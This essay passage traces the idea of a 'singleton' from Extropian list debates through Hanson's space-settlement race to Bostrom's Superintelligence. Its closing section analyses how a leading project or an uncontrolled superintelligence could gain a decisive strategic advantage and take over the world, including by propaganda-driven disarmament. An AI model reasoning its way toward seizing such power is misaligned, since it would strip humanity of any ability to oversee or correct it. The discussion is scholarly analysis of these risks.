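James Hughes thought people who worried about catastrophe were still too afraid of government. In a talk to a group of them, *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) complained of a "strong libertarian bias" and picked out a remark by a speaker called Anders, presumably Sandberg, that the risks of government are quite severe. Hughes answered that anarchy has risks too, and claimed that even Stalin's worst excesses affected the average Soviet citizen less than the lack of a government affects the average Somali.

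Hughes had favoured world government since 1978, but his proposals built on existing institutions. He wanted a standing United Nations army, because badly trained peacekeepers had committed abuses, and international police able to track down people who broke treaties on nanotechnology or biological weapons. Equipment for making DNA would need a licence and carry a location tracker. To check on states, he preferred inspectors backed by soldiers. He pointed out that if international troops had backed the inspections in Iraq, the inspectors would have found nothing, and the invasion might never have happened. This is a better answer to uncertain intelligence than Bostrom's, though it still depends on the inspectors knowing where to look.

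The Somali comparison does not resolve Sandberg's worry. People fled both Somalia and the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union eventually collapsed, partly under pressure from outside. Under a world government, there would be nowhere to flee and no outside pressure. Hughes also admitted that a quarter to a half of humanity lived under some form of authoritarian rule, so a representative world body would have to seat "extremely odious regimes". He wanted to democratise them first, but that could take longer than inventing the weapons.

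### What came of it

No government adopted Joy's proposal of relinquishment or gave the nanofactory to a world administration, but the ideas did reach arms control specialists. *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* took up Joy's warning and called on the non-proliferation regime to deal with nanotechnology. Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, studied how states might restrict military uses in advance, and Ibrügger (2005) drafted *The Security Implications of Nanotechnology* for NATO's Parliamentary Assembly. But HCSS's *Future Issue Nanotechnology* (2009), a Dutch review of 59 studies of the future, found it unclear whether the technology would set off an arms race.

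The public debate took a different direction. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits Joy with alerting many watchdog groups, including ETC, which called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until safety questions were settled. Yet according to The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, the only broad policy agreement concerned the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment. Nanoparticles, which are used in products such as sunscreen, do not copy themselves.

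Meanwhile, nobody built an assembler. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued from 2001 that it could not work, because a robot's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that his design didn't need such fingers. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve. Open Philanthropy (2015) recorded, in notes of a conversation with Drexler, that "nanotechnology" by then often referred to largely unrelated work on materials and small devices. Drexler had played down gray goo in 2004, when he and Phoenix argued that useful factories didn't need machines able to survive in the wild, but they still worried about deliberate weapons and arms races.

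So the proposals never had a real test. Gubrud's forecast was for the first few decades of this century, so it still has some time to come true, but nobody has built the machine he assumed would be fast and cheap. This weakens any case for giving a world authority new powers because of nanotechnology in particular. It matters less to the general argument, which applies to any cheap weapon that one person can make in a small space. Hughes was already shifting to that argument in 2008, when he told his audience that satellites could spot a nuclear plant fairly easily, but that a laboratory for engineered germs might fit into a quarter of the room they were sitting in.

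## What is a singleton, and is the idea politically neutral?

Some two hundred governments each decide what to forbid and where to search, which is a problem if one person can make a cheap weapon in a small room. A world state could end this division of authority, but so might a very powerful machine or a rule that everyone enforced on everyone else. Bostrom calls any such arrangement a "singleton", a term he borrowed from set theory, where it means a set with only one member.

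### The word on the Extropian list

Bostrom was using the word "singleton" on the Extropian list by September 1998, when he worked at the London School of Economics, though later writers often date the concept to 2005, as Splice Today's *A Future World Order* (2024) does. Eliezer Yudkowsky had described Bostrom's idea as a "noncompetitive ecology", and Bostrom replied that this could mislead. He had defined a singleton as a power with no external competition, limited only by physical nature and its own standards. Life inside it could be as competitive as that power chose. He called the claim that a permanent singleton would form in the "non-distant future" the singleton thesis, and mentioned a long, unfinished paper on the subject.

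A libertarian would find this early definition alarming, because a power bound only by self-imposed standards could take away any right its subjects have.

The word came up again in November, in the thread *SI: Singleton and programming*. Yudkowsky (1998) claimed that ideal efficiency requires a single superhuman entity, and asked whether the human race needs five billion copies of the ability to walk. Anders Sandberg replied that it does, because otherwise a fault in the central server could handicap everybody at once. Yudkowsky thought five copies might be enough, and pointed out that five billion identical ones could all fail in the same way. Sandberg also asked what the efficiency was for, and argued that when a goal is vague or depends on complex information, top-down designs tend to do worse than bottom-up ones. This is close to More's argument that no body of experts can run a complex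 society.

Two days later, Bostrom (1998) admitted that he was still looking for a "really good definition". He explained that a singleton could contain many independent minds, and that he cared less about whether it was one mind than about whether the world as a whole wasted its resources. A singleton could adopt any of a large number of goals, including letting humans and their successors pursue their own goals without coercion.

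Another subscriber, McCluskey (1998), answered that the right name for this was "noncoercive world government". He thought the phrase sounded odd because it would be hard to get everything Bostrom wanted at once. Bostrom replied the same day with the example of people living as uploads, minds running on computers. The singleton could make it physically impossible for them to injure or rob one another, or to stop others by force from joining a community of their choice. Some people's desires would still go unsatisfied, but that is different from coercing them.

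The example works fairly well for theft, since a world in which nobody can steal needs no police to punish thieves. But some rules require judgement. To stop a community from holding its members by force, the singleton would have to tell contented members from frightened ones, which would mean looking closely at how they live. Even if the uploads could not coerce each other, they would still be subject to the power of whoever chose the rules and programmed their world. An upload who thought a rule unjust could not break it, even in protest.

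In December, Hanson (1998) suggested that Bostrom was describing what economists call Pareto optimality, a situation in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. One could then describe the world as optimising something rather than as a set of agents in conflict. In the earlier arms race, if North and South both build the weapon and score 3, the outcome is not Pareto optimal, because both could have scored 8. Mutual restraint is Pareto optimal, but so is the outcome in which North alone builds and scores 10 while South scores 1, since any change that helps South hurts North. On Hanson's reading, a singleton could therefore be very good for one party and terrible for everyone else.

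### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom used the word "singleton" in print in 2002, in an appendix to *Existential Risks*, for an organisation with "only one independent agent" at its highest level. He expanded on this in *What is a Singleton?*, written in 2005 and published in a philosophy journal in 2006. By then he no longer treated efficiency as part of the idea. He now required a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its two main powers are to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

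The United Nations is not a singleton because it cannot tax people or move a great power's border against that power's will. A world government on Earth would not be one either if there were independent space colonies or aliens within reach, because it would then have rivals.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom's other examples include a superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to stop, and an upload that had enhanced its own mind and taken over the world. Two further examples have no ruler. All advanced individuals or cultures might come to accept the same basic values, or a single moral code might spread everywhere because its followers reward one another for obeying it.

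Bostrom also warned against picturing a singleton as a large, rigid human bureaucracy that always tries to expand. Like a liberal democratic state, it could contain a great variety of people with different aims. If it were a machine, it might only guarantee security and a few other conditions. It would then be a smaller government than most libertarians have lived under, so people might hardly notice it.

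### What it could solve and what it could ruin

According to Bostrom, every possible singleton shares the ability to solve global coordination problems. He listed four that might matter for humanity's future. Arms races are expensive even if they never end in war. A race to settle space might use up resources that belong to everyone, as Hanson had predicted. Evolution might take a direction nobody wants. The fourth is extreme inequality, in which one state, group or person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm or rob everyone else.

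Inequality fits the list less well than the others. In a coordination problem everyone gains from cooperation, but the winner of a race between states might prefer winning to cooperating. Suppose ten states are competing for a prize worth 100, and each has a one in ten chance of taking it all. Sharing the prize gives each state a certain 10, the same as its average winnings from the race, so a cautious government would rather share. If one state pulls ahead and its chance rises to 60%, it can expect 60 on average and has little reason to accept 10. An agreement to share is therefore possible only while nobody knows who will win, which is presumably why Bostrom wrote of a singleton created in advance. He also noted that the winner might itself become a singleton. In that case, the choice is between a singleton that most states agree to and one that the winner imposes on them.

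Bostrom thought the main danger of a singleton was that it would turn out badly. States go bad too, but "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." As under any world government, there would be nowhere to flee and no outside pressure. Bostrom added that inventions could no longer arrive from abroad, and that reformers would have no example of a more successful country to copy. He suggested that a good singleton might reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies inside it, though one that had already gone bad could abolish them.

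Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten equally populous states has a one in ten chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, independently of the others, and that a singleton has the same chance. On average, a tenth of humanity ends up under tyranny either way. But the chance that everyone does is one in ten with a singleton and one in ten billion with ten states. A person who worries about the permanent loss of humanity's whole potential should therefore strongly prefer the ten states.

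Now suppose that each government again has a one in ten chance of failing, but that failure means releasing a weapon that kills everybody. With a singleton, the chance of extinction is one in ten. With ten states it is about 65%, because one failure anywhere is enough. Having many states therefore limits the harm from failures that stay inside a border but raises the risk from failures that spread. This is why the same person can fear both world government and its absence, although the real chances are unknown and a singleton might be more or less likely to fail than an ordinary state.

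Bostrom also wrote that some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy, which might outweigh the gains from coordination. Trying to create one by force in a multipolar world, with several independent powers at the top level, could be very dangerous. He added that trying to prevent one could also be costly and risky in some situations.

### Will one form?

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called it an open question, but thought it "more likely true than not". The hypothesis is weaker than the claim he made in 1998, which required the singleton to be permanent and to arrive fairly soon. A singleton that formed in ten thousand years and collapsed a century later would apparently make the hypothesis true.

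A singleton still has to form before humanity dies out. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. If the chance of extinction before any singleton formed were 25%, a singleton would have to form in more than two thirds of the remaining cases for the hypothesis to be more likely true than not. The required share is probably somewhat lower, because some of the disasters he had in mind, such as a repressive world government, are themselves singletons.

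His main evidence was a long historical trend. People have lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now have multinational organisations and regional alliances as well. If the trend continues, it leads to a singleton. But the trend has not been smooth. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, largely because empires broke up. Small groups have also often united against a common enemy, and the last two blocs on Earth would have no common enemy. They might go on balancing each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for about forty years.

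Bostrom answers that a shared danger could take the place of an enemy. He thought support for a singleton might grow as coordination problems became more obvious, especially after a war fought with weapons of mass destruction. World wars that killed tens of millions led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, but neither body took away the great powers' independence. Bostrom also allowed that "enlightened resistance" might make a singleton less likely if the singleton's costs outweighed its benefits.

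Alternatively, one power might win. Bostrom thought a state or group with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology could stop everyone else from catching up. He had argued for a version of this on the Extropian list in August 1997, before he used the word "singleton" there. Carl Feynman, another subscriber, had objected that nanotechnology would advance in stages, each needing thousands of years of work by very talented people, so the world would have experience of weaker weapons before anyone built the strongest. Bostrom doubted that progress would be so slow. Even if it were, he thought a multipolar order would not last, because either the powers would negotiate a merger or the stronger would destroy the weaker.

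Mark Grant had mocked this kind of prediction by imagining Extropian lists in 1937 and 1337 whose subscribers were sure that the first power with nuclear weapons or gunpowder, respectively, would rule the world. Grant argued that a balance of power soon forms if several groups can develop the technology. The nuclear case supports him, since the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not conquer its rivals. Bostrom had allowed for exceptions when neither side can be confident that it is stronger, or when the stronger side has an absolute moral objection to attacking. Something like both probably applied in the 1940s, when the United States had few bombs and much of its public would have opposed an unprovoked war. Real powers may be in a similar position most of the time. Still, Grant conceded that by the 1990s one group might already be strong enough to prevent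 competing research.

Bostrom expected some technologies to make a singleton easier to form, including better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, communications and artificial intelligence. He thought a singleton with enough control over its subjects might be "perpetually stable". He expected cryptography to hinder singletons that rely on strong central control, much as Hal Finney and the cypherpunks hoped. It would probably also hinder a self-enforcing moral code, because people cannot reward or punish a stranger whose conduct they cannot see. A singleton based on shared values would be the hardest to prevent with encryption, since people who already agree do not need watching.

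### Is the concept neutral?

In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom proposed a way to keep values out of discussions of the future. Instead of telling people what they should do, one can tell them which action would be most efficient if they wanted a certain result, which is a purely factual claim. His note on singletons mostly keeps to this standard. It says that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral", and its definition does not favour a republic over a dictatorship or a machine. Bostrom offered the advantages of a singleton as reasons for favouring one of a good type.

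But defining a concept also means choosing what to classify by. Bostrom classified world orders by whether they can solve global coordination problems, so a free world republic and a brutal world dictatorship are both singletons, while a peaceful world of independent democracies is not. Someone who cared most about escape could classify worlds by whether a persecuted person has somewhere to go. That would separate the independent democracies from both singletons, but it would also put a world of independent states with closed borders in the same group as the dictatorship. Bostrom listed emigration among the protections a singleton would remove, so he knew that escape matters, but he did not use it to define his categories.

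An agency that can solve every coordination problem must be able to overrule any state or person who refuses to cooperate. Calling this power "the ability to solve global coordination problems" makes it sound like a benefit, while calling it "the ability to overrule everybody" makes it sound like a threat.

Bostrom had a good reason to group different forms of government under one concept. If only a singleton can solve some problems that threaten the whole species, then whether a world has one could matter more in the long run than how it is governed. But independent states have solved some global problems without a higher authority, for example by phasing out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Bostrom observed in 2002 that imperfect regulation might be enough for such chemicals, whereas one breach of a ban on destructive replicators could be fatal. States can therefore coordinate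 to different degrees, and problems differ in how much coordination they need. Dividing worlds into those with and without a singleton is useful for problems like replicators, but it leaves out much that matters for the others.

The concept of a singleton is neutral about which singleton to prefer, and largely neutral about whether to want one. It is less neutral about what matters most in a political order, because it draws attention to the problems that divided power cannot solve.

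### A code with nobody in charge

The self-enforcing moral code is the hardest example to fit to the definition. Suppose every state agrees to trade only with states that refrain from building the new weapon and that refuse to trade with anyone who breaks the rule. If a state loses 4 points when it loses all trade, North will refrain, just as it did when a central power took 4 points from it. Nobody has to be in charge, and a state that dislikes the code may still do better by obeying it.

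The difficulty comes with cases the code does not mention. Suppose South builds a factory that can copy itself and says it makes only furniture. Some followers think the factory counts as a weapon and stop trading with South, while others carry on. Each group believes the other has broken the code by trading, or refusing to trade, with the wrong states, so the followers end up punishing each other. A court could settle the question, but then the court is the decision-making agency, or part of it. Without a court, the code can only deal with problems its writers foresaw.

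Bostrom required the code to be prescriptive enough to produce "effectively coordinated goal-oriented behavior" across the world, so he could say that my furniture factory example shows a code that doesn't meet this requirement.

Such a code would need a procedure for settling new questions, which would make it hard to distinguish from a very decentralised government.

A possible defence is that a world could perhaps make decisions with no one in charge, as a person does with no single brain cell in charge. Similarly, an Effective Altruism Forum entry created by a user named Pablo counts humanity as a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. This fits the moral code better than Bostrom's wording does, but "roughly" makes being a singleton a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. A world with a good treaty system and a few rogue states might already be halfway to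 being a singleton.

Shared values raise a similar problem. People who each want their own country's victory above all else have the same kind of value, but it gives them a reason to fight. They need to want the same state of the world and agree on how to reach it, since even two doctors trying to cure the same patient can disagree about the treatment. Agreement also might not come about gently. In 1997, Bostrom imagined a civilisation in which one of two religions was bound to arise. Whichever arose would win local power, then spread and secure itself with drugs and brain implants until it dominated the Earth. Everyone would end up sharing its values, though through a process few liberals would call convergence.

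### Can so broad an idea predict anything?

Bostrom wanted the concept for forecasting. Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularised the singularity, had argued that nobody could know what lay beyond it. Bostrom disagreed in his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 collection of replies. He argued that if many independent agents compete after the singularity, economic reasoning should predict some of what they do, whatever they want. But he suspected that there might not be many such agents. In that case, a forecaster should ask what values the creators of the first superintelligence will have, because it will be able to remake the world to suit those values. A superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn matter into park benches would do so, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build such a machine.

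A forecaster can therefore use the distinction to decide whether to study the competition or the winner's goals. It also gave Bostrom a reason to think about the question early. He told people on the list who trusted the singularity to take care of itself that several outcomes might be possible, and that human choices made beforehand might determine which one occurred.

But this method works only if the singleton acts as though it had one consistent set of goals, and the definition does not require that. A world republic might have three equal voting blocs that must choose between spending on defence, on space and on its poorest regions. The first bloc ranks them in that order. The second prefers space, then the poor regions, then defence, and the third prefers the poor regions, then defence, then space. Majorities therefore prefer defence to space, space to the poor regions, and the poor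 regions to defence. The republic's government is unchallengeable, but it has no consistent ranking of its aims, so the result may depend on the order of the votes.

Bostrom's concept supports only claims about what singletons in general could do, such as stopping an arms race. Forecasting what one will do requires knowing what kind of singleton it is. The forecast is fairly easy for a machine with a fixed goal. For a world republic, it requires studying the voters, parties and constitution, as it would for any other state.

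## Why might evolution and space settlement call for a singleton?

Robin Hanson in 1998 and Bostrom in 2004 considered which competitors would survive if no singleton formed. Hanson examined the settlement of space, and Bostrom examined the future of minds. Both described worlds in which the population thrives while much of what people value disappears, even if nobody wants that result.

### Racing to the next star

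In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight and matter if alien civilisations are common. He announced the paper on the Extropian list in March 1998, and thanks Bostrom, Sandberg, Finney and Dai for comments. He credits the paper's starting point to Carl Feynman, who had argued with Bostrom about nanotechnology the year before.

In Hanson's model, colonists send out "seeds" that could be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. A seed that reaches a star builds a colony from local materials, and the colony launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over an unsettled star, so the first to arrive keeps it. Colonists have different preferences, which their descendants mostly inherit.

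Suppose a colony launches 200 seeds and one in a hundred survives the journey, so that it founds two new colonies on average. Descendants that launched earlier, with only 100 seeds, would still replace themselves and would pull ahead of the others. Their own descendants could make the same trade until they had nothing left to give up for speed. Hanson concludes that at a stable frontier colonists put every resource they can into speed, and each colony has, on average, exactly one seed that survives to found another.

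Two invented types of colonist show the effect. Each star offers 100 units of resources. Savers use 40 on seeds and live on the other 60, while Burners use 90 on seeds and live on 10. The extra investment gets Burners to the next star in 100 years, while Savers need 125. If both set out together along the same row of stars, the Burners reach the first star 25 years before the Savers and the tenth 250 years before them. The Savers find every star occupied, and a thousand stars that could have supported 60,000 units' worth of living support 10,000.

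A few Burners would be enough to start this. One Burner ship among a thousand Saver ships gains 25 years on its neighbours at every stop, and its descendants can spread sideways into stars the Savers haven't reached.

This race differs from the arms race between North and South, where each state did better by building no matter what the other did. Suppose two groups that care only about comfortable living could divide the thousand stars. If both save, each gets 500 stars and 30,000 units to live on. A group that burns while the other saves gets nearly all the stars but only 10,000 units, so it has no reason to cheat. But if it expects the other group to burn, it should burn too, because 5,000 units are better than almost none. Two groups that trusted each other could therefore avoid the race without a ruler, but a third group that cares only about spreading would spoil the arrangement.

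Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning trunks. Behind the frontier, the resources that support rapid growth are gone, but starlight and other slow sources remain, so such a wave could have passed our solar system without our noticing. He admits that he hardly considered slower waves, which might recover some of the loss. Savers who can live on what remains and travel at 80% of the Burners' speed would, at any given time, have reached about half the volume of space the Burners had (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

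In *Burning Cosmic Commons*, a post from March 1999, Hanson told the list that the planetary science journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper, but he still cited it as a working paper in 2008. In the plain-language version, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. That claim is modest compared with a proposal for a world authority, which Hanson did not make.

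### Bostrom's thriving worlds without happiness

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued against the belief that evolution tends to produce ever more worthwhile forms of life. He thought humanity was in an evolutionary disequilibrium, because people use contraception and spend money on hobbies, and those who cared only about leaving descendants would eventually outnumber them. This could happen much faster among minds running on computers, since they could copy themselves whenever they could pay for the hardware.

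Bostrom called his first scenario the Mindless Outsourcers. An uploaded person who is bad at arithmetic buys a specialised module to do it. Modules work best with minds that share a standard format, so people who reorganise their minds to fit the standard can use more modules and earn more. They next outsource planning, then judgement, until a module even decides what to outsource. Competitors who keep these functions for themselves fall behind. The result is an economy of highly complex and intelligent structures that do science and trade with one another, but perhaps with nobody there to enjoy it.

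This depends on whether consciousness is useful, which nobody knows. If any system able to plan and judge well has to be conscious, outsourcing would change who is conscious without ending consciousness. If unconscious systems can do the same work more cheaply, competition would eliminate consciousness without customers noticing.

In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, consciousness survives without the enjoyable parts of life. Suppose an uploaded worker pays $24 a day for computing time and earns $1.25 an hour. A worker who works 20 hours a day earns $25 and can save towards making a copy of itself. One who works 16 hours and spends the rest on music and friends earns $20 and goes broke. As copies of the first worker multiply, wages fall, and once they reach $1 an hour, only a worker who never stops can pay for its computing time. Bostrom imagined a life of "non-stop high-intensity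 drudgery" that produced tiny economic gains.

Jokes and music may have evolved partly to advertise a healthy mind to mates and allies, but Bostrom doubted that this would preserve them, since future minds might prove their quality in ways that use fewer resources. He also distinguished a type of being that dwindles to nothing from one that only loses its share of the economy. If the economy grows a thousandfold while people with hobbies go from owning all of it to owning 1%, they are still ten times richer, though somebody has to protect their property from the owners of the other 99%.

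Hanson accepts much of the prediction but disputes how bleak it is. He compares frontier life to that of wild animals and of most humans in history, who lived near subsistence, and thinks his colonists could still find value, nobility and happiness in it. Selection might also produce workers who love their work, but it could as easily produce workers driven by fear, so economics alone isn't enough to tell whether a tough life would be happy or miserable.

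### Why Bostrom wanted control over evolution

If unguided evolution leads to a terrible outcome, Bostrom saw two ways to redirect it. One is to prevent harmful types of mind from arising. Computers can copy a mind almost without error, so accidental mutation might be a small problem, but somebody could still design a harmful type on purpose. The other is to change which types succeed, for example by taxing minds that have given up everything except work and subsidising those that have not. In the example above, this could let the worker with friends pay the bill.

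A single country cannot do this for long. Suppose the world consists of ten equally populous states. If nine adopt the policy and grow by 1% a year while the tenth refuses and grows by 2%, the tenth will have half the world's population after about 223 years. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run.

The holdout example supports his claim about the direction, but the other nine states have two centuries to bargain, restrict trade or make threats. States in a race between self-copying weapons factories would have far less time. But if the tenth state's population were software that doubled every month, it would overtake the other nine within four months.

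### Would anything less than a singleton do?

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, treats this as an open question. He wrote the paper under Ben Garfinkel's supervision at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the successor to Allan Dafoe's programme at FHI. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they won the fights over territory.

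Assadi thinks a world government could prevent such a future, but that strong agreements among many independent powers, or a lasting advantage of defence over attack, could in principle prevent it too. As an example of agreement, he cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots and moved along one spot each day. They monitored one another and needed no outside authority. A defensive advantage lets a community live as it likes because nobody can take its land. The Andaman islanders had this protection until ships could reach them.

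If all three are missing, he thinks it hard to see how anyone could stop the competition. This gives a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who puts each of the three at 70% should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 34% or more. Getting below 1% would require lowering all three to about 20%, which means being rather confident about each one. The formula leaves out the chance that humanity dies out first, and Assadi recommends no particular numbers. Still, the formula shows that dismissing the danger takes more confidence about the distant future than most people can justify.

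Assadi's list also shows a weakness in Bostrom's inference. If "singleton" means a world government, the claim that only a singleton could control evolution is false, or at least unproven, because agreements and defences might do it. Bostrom defines the term more broadly, so that even a worldwide moral code that people enforce on each other can qualify. But then any arrangement strong enough to control evolution is likely to count as a singleton, and the claim is little help in deciding which institutions to build.

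Limits on a few kinds of competition might be enough. A treaty could require every state to tax mindless labour, or forbid anyone to claim more stars than they can use, and leave territory, defence and ordinary taxes to its members. Such a treaty would be less than a singleton even on the broad definition. Over thousands of years, competitors would probably find a way round the rules, and the treaty might fail unless its members could add new ones. It might then grow into a singleton, though much more slowly than a world government founded for that purpose would.

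Any such arrangement has to last. Assadi points out that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth ceases to support life. A permanent one could become a permanent tyranny, so he urges great caution about promoting world government and thinks agreements may be more promising. He also doubts that anyone could do much, because we have less reason to trust our plans for stopping competition the more it governs history.

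### Could patient colonists keep their values?

Assadi also considers groups that compete as hard as anyone until they are safe, and only then live as they want. In the stars example, these colonists would behave exactly like Burners while unclaimed stars remained ahead, then stop.

Suppose every settled star leads to two more, for ten generations, until no unclaimed star is within reach. That makes 1,023 stars, of which 512 belong to the last generation. The patient colonists keep 10 units at each of the first 511 stars and all 100 at each of the last 512, because there is nothing left to race for. They keep 55% of all the resources. Savers with no rivals would have kept 80%, so the race still wastes resources, but it leaves far more than the Burners' way of life suggests. The plan works only if the colonists eventually run out of new stars, which they probably will, since the expansion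 of the universe is carrying distant galaxies beyond the reach of any ship.

Even the Mindless Outsourcers might be less final on this view, because a machine with no experiences could carry an instruction to create happy people at the end. Someone would have to care enough to include the instruction, and it would have to be protected from later deletion. Assadi notes that error-correcting software might preserve complicated values indefinitely, whereas later generations of humans tend to disagree with earlier ones. He is less sure that people would give up present enjoyment for such distant benefits.

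Hanson's later account supports the same conclusion. He argued in 2008 that colonists who leave a few settlers behind would lose very little speed, and that conquering a developed star would take more resources than attackers could gain from it. A few settlers per region could therefore turn the burnt-out space behind the frontier from "dead and empty to lively and full". The settlers' values would depend on which early colonists happened to leave people behind, a practice that selection works against only weakly.

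The defenders' advantage might not hold, since Hanson allowed that weapons able to destroy a distant colony could be cheap even if conquest was not. Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued in Nautilus that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply, calls this picture of lawless conflict largely flawed and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. If Torres is right, patient colonists might not survive to benefit from the stars they settle, and the case for agreeing on rules before anyone leaves would be stronger.

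Any such agreement would have a deadline. Hanson thought a strong central government could control the race if it ensured that all colonists had nearly the same personality and policed one another. While the economy near Earth is growing quickly, richer and better-equipped ships can overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth slows, the fastest colonists get too far away for threats or rewards to reach them. Hanson declined to praise or condemn the uncoordinated outcome, saying his view would depend on the realistic alternatives. He also doubts that a world government would stay competent without rivals. On his account, the race to the stars is no reason to set one up soon, because the deadline falls only after interstellar travel is possible and growth at home has slowed, though Bostrom's working minds could arrive long before that.

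## How did Superintelligence connect singletons to AI?

Hanson's deadline for agreeing on rules is a long way off, after the invention of interstellar travel. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) described how a singleton might form much sooner, perhaps within days of somebody building a superintelligence, a mind that greatly outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. He argued that the first project to build one might get far enough ahead of everybody else to take over the world. If the project couldn't control its superintelligence, the machine might take over instead.

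Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A singleton forms only if the holder goes on to suppress its rivals, so he had to argue both that somebody might get the advantage and that they would probably use it.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Whether the leader gets that far ahead depends on its head start and on the length of the "takeoff", Bostrom's term for the transition from human-level machines to superintelligence. Suppose the leader reaches human level six months before its nearest rival, and both take equally long to complete the takeoff.

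| Length of the transition | Rival's position when the leader finishes | Likely result on Bostrom's account |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | Still twenty weeks from starting | Leader gets a decisive strategic advantage |
| Two years | Eighteen months in | Could go either way |
| Twenty years | Nineteen and a half years in | Several projects finish close together |

The outcome of a two-year transition is hard to predict because progress may not be steady. Bostrom expected it to speed up after the "crossover", the point at which the machine does most of the work of improving itself. If the crossover comes after eighteen months, the leader becomes superintelligent just as a rival six months behind reaches the crossover. In Bostrom's example, the transition takes one year and the crossover comes after nine months, so the leader finishes three months before that rival reaches the crossover.

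In *Superintelligence*, the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows equals the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, outside researchers double the machine's ability every eighteen months until it contributes as much to its own improvement as they do. The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and within about eighteen months of this crossover the machine's ability has grown a thousandfold. By then, a rival on the same curve but six months behind would have grown less than fourfold since its own crossover.

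This result depends on the machine getting easier to improve as it gets smarter. If the difficulty stays constant and the machine does all the work itself, its ability doubles at regular intervals. With a doubling time of eighteen months, a six-month lead would never put a project more than about 26% ahead of its rival. With a doubling time of one month, the same lead would make the leader's machine 64 times as capable as its rival's. Bostrom gave some reasons to expect easy gains around human level. Once a machine could understand what it read, it might absorb much of the internet in weeks, and its owners could rent thousands more computers to run it. He thought a transition of years or less was more likely than one of decades, but he conceded that nobody knew how hard the later improvements would be.

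Six months is an ordinary lead by historical standards. Bostrom compared the United States and the Soviet Union in six Cold War technologies and found gaps from about one month, for putting a person in space, to about sixty months, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Leads also shrink when rivals copy or steal the technology. Bostrom pointed out that a machine made of loyal parts has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe, though he added in a note that software is easy to steal on a memory stick.

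Bostrom also expected a state to nationalise any project on its territory that looked close to success, and perhaps to steal or destroy a foreign one. Watching the few best-funded projects would be fairly easy, but stopping everyone else would require much broader surveillance, because in 2014 he thought AI research needed only a personal computer. A transition lasting decades would give states time to set up "mass surveillance of AI researchers" if they needed it. He listed this as an option but did not recommend it.

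### Would the winner take over?

In Superintelligence, Bostrom used Mark Grant's nuclear example from the Extropian list to ask why the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured threatening or launching a first strike on the Soviet Union. The United States proposed a gentler option, the Baruch plan, in 1946. It would have put uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected it because the Soviet Union would have been outvoted.

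Bostrom listed several things that restrain people in this position. Most of them gain less from each extra unit of wealth or territory, so they avoid huge gambles, just as few people would stake all their savings on an even chance of doubling them. Some refuse to do certain things whatever the gain, and most are unsure how a seizure of power would turn out. Conspirators also have to fear one another, because if sixty members of a group of a hundred can shut out the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can later shut out the other twenty-five. Conquest by nuclear war would also have cost an enormous number of lives.

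An artificial agent might lack all of these restraints. It could value the billionth star as much as the first, and it would have no fellow conspirators to fear. A human government with superintelligent help might have to sacrifice almost nothing to form a singleton. Bostrom imagined a country that could disarm every other at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or use brilliantly designed propaganda to persuade most of the world's people to lay down their arms. If the aim were to benefit everybody through a fair and representative world government, he wrote, "it is not clear that there would be even a cogent moral objection" to making the advantage permanent.

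One objection is that a people who give up their defences because of propaganda they could not resist have not consented in the ordinary sense, and if the arrangement is permanent, they can't change their minds later. Bostrom's conditions require the government to be fair and representative, but before the takeover only the holder of the advantage could decide whether its plan met them.

Bostrom predicted that a power with a large enough lead in superintelligence would probably form a singleton. He said that whether this would be good depends on the singleton and on the alternative.

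### A world with several superintelligences

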